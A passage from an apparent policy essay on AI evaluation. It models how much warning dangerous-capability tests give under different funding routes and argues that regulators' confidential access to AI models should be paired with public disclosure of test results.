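where L is the lag before downloadable models gain the ability, D is the time needed to fund and build the test, and s is how long before the ability first appears that somebody starts the work. If W is negative, the ability is already in free circulation when the test is ready.

Suppose L is 6.5 months, building a test takes four months, and nobody starts until a leading model shows signs of the ability, so s is zero.

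| Source of money | Time to get it | D | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund that already has the money | None | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| A quick round of grants | 3 months | 7 months | Half a month too late |
| A new request in the US federal budget | 16 months | 20 months | 13.5 months too late |

The 16 months come from NIST's budget schedule, and the other times are assumptions. To get three months of warning through a new budget request, the government would have to start 16.5 months before the ability appeared. If time horizons doubled every four months, it would need tasks about 17 times as long as models could do when it started. Test makers can write tasks that long, but they would have to guess which ones will matter.

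Keeping the test private doesn't solve this problem, since somebody still has to build it. Private testing can give earlier warning, because an evaluator inside the company may see an ability months before the model is released. However, only the people the evaluator can tell get that extra time.

A late test can still show how many downloadable models already have the ability, which helps hospitals, software companies and governments decide which defenses to improve. The lag also differs between skills and could lengthen if leading developers pull further ahead. But waiting until a dangerous model appears to start raising money for a cyber test is a poor plan. A permanent fund that could pay for a test within weeks would be much more useful, even if it were smaller.

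### Whether regulators need publicity or only access

Some people would reply that the public doesn't need to see any of this as long as regulators do. Officials who can inspect unreleased models, confidential data and classified information about weapons often know more than they could learn from any published test. Companies may speak more frankly to them in private, and secrecy keeps useful details from attackers and rival developers. A regulator can also act on what it learns, for example by delaying a release, while a researcher who reads a public report can only object.

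Bank supervision in the United States is partly confidential. Examiners look at a bank's private records and don't publish the rating they give it. Anthropic has compared METR's embedded staff to resident bank examiners. But banks must also publish audited accounts, and the Federal Reserve publishes stress test results for each bank it tests. Confidential inspection therefore adds to a large public record that investors and journalists can check. AI companies don't yet have a comparable record.

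Evaluators also need the company's consent unless a law requires access. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. In December, the British government told Parliament that the institute still tests the world's most capable models before their release. That may be true of most of them, but it doesn't give the institute a right to test any particular model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence, and one of its suggested questions was whether they should decide for themselves if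 a model needs independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

Other governments get even less. A country without a testing institute has to trust an ally that has one, whose interests may differ from its own. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that a British parliamentary committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models as evidence of Britain's weak position. The US government has also declined to publish its AI security framework, so foreign officials who learn that the US has cleared a model might not know what standard it met.

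Within a country, a regulator's access isn't the same as Parliament's. In September 2026, a committee complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that the AI Security Institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date during a recess. The institute gave evidence the following month, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began what became a long-term inquiry, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But elected politicians are supposed to judge whether the regulator is doing its job, and for that they need to see the evidence as well as hold a public hearing.

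People also have to trust that officials are independent. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government how it had assessed conflicts of interest before letting Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Clifford's case shows why people might want to check official findings about AI companies, though it isn't evidence that anyone altered a test. People can't check those findings if all the evidence is confidential.

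Researchers lose the chance to find mistakes and build on the results. METR's criticism of the February risk report was useful partly because it was public, so anyone designing a staff survey can now avoid the problems it identified. If METR had sent its comments only to a regulator, Anthropic might have fixed its survey while other companies went on making the same mistakes.

Voters need to know which models were tested, including those used only inside companies, who tested them, and whether any crossed a threshold. They also need to know when the evaluator thinks a company has withheld something important. Very little of this would help a competitor or an attacker, and a government could require developers to publish it. Voters don't need the rest, such as the training data or the questions in a weapons test, which the AI Office, the AI Security Institute or a small group of legislators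 could read in private.
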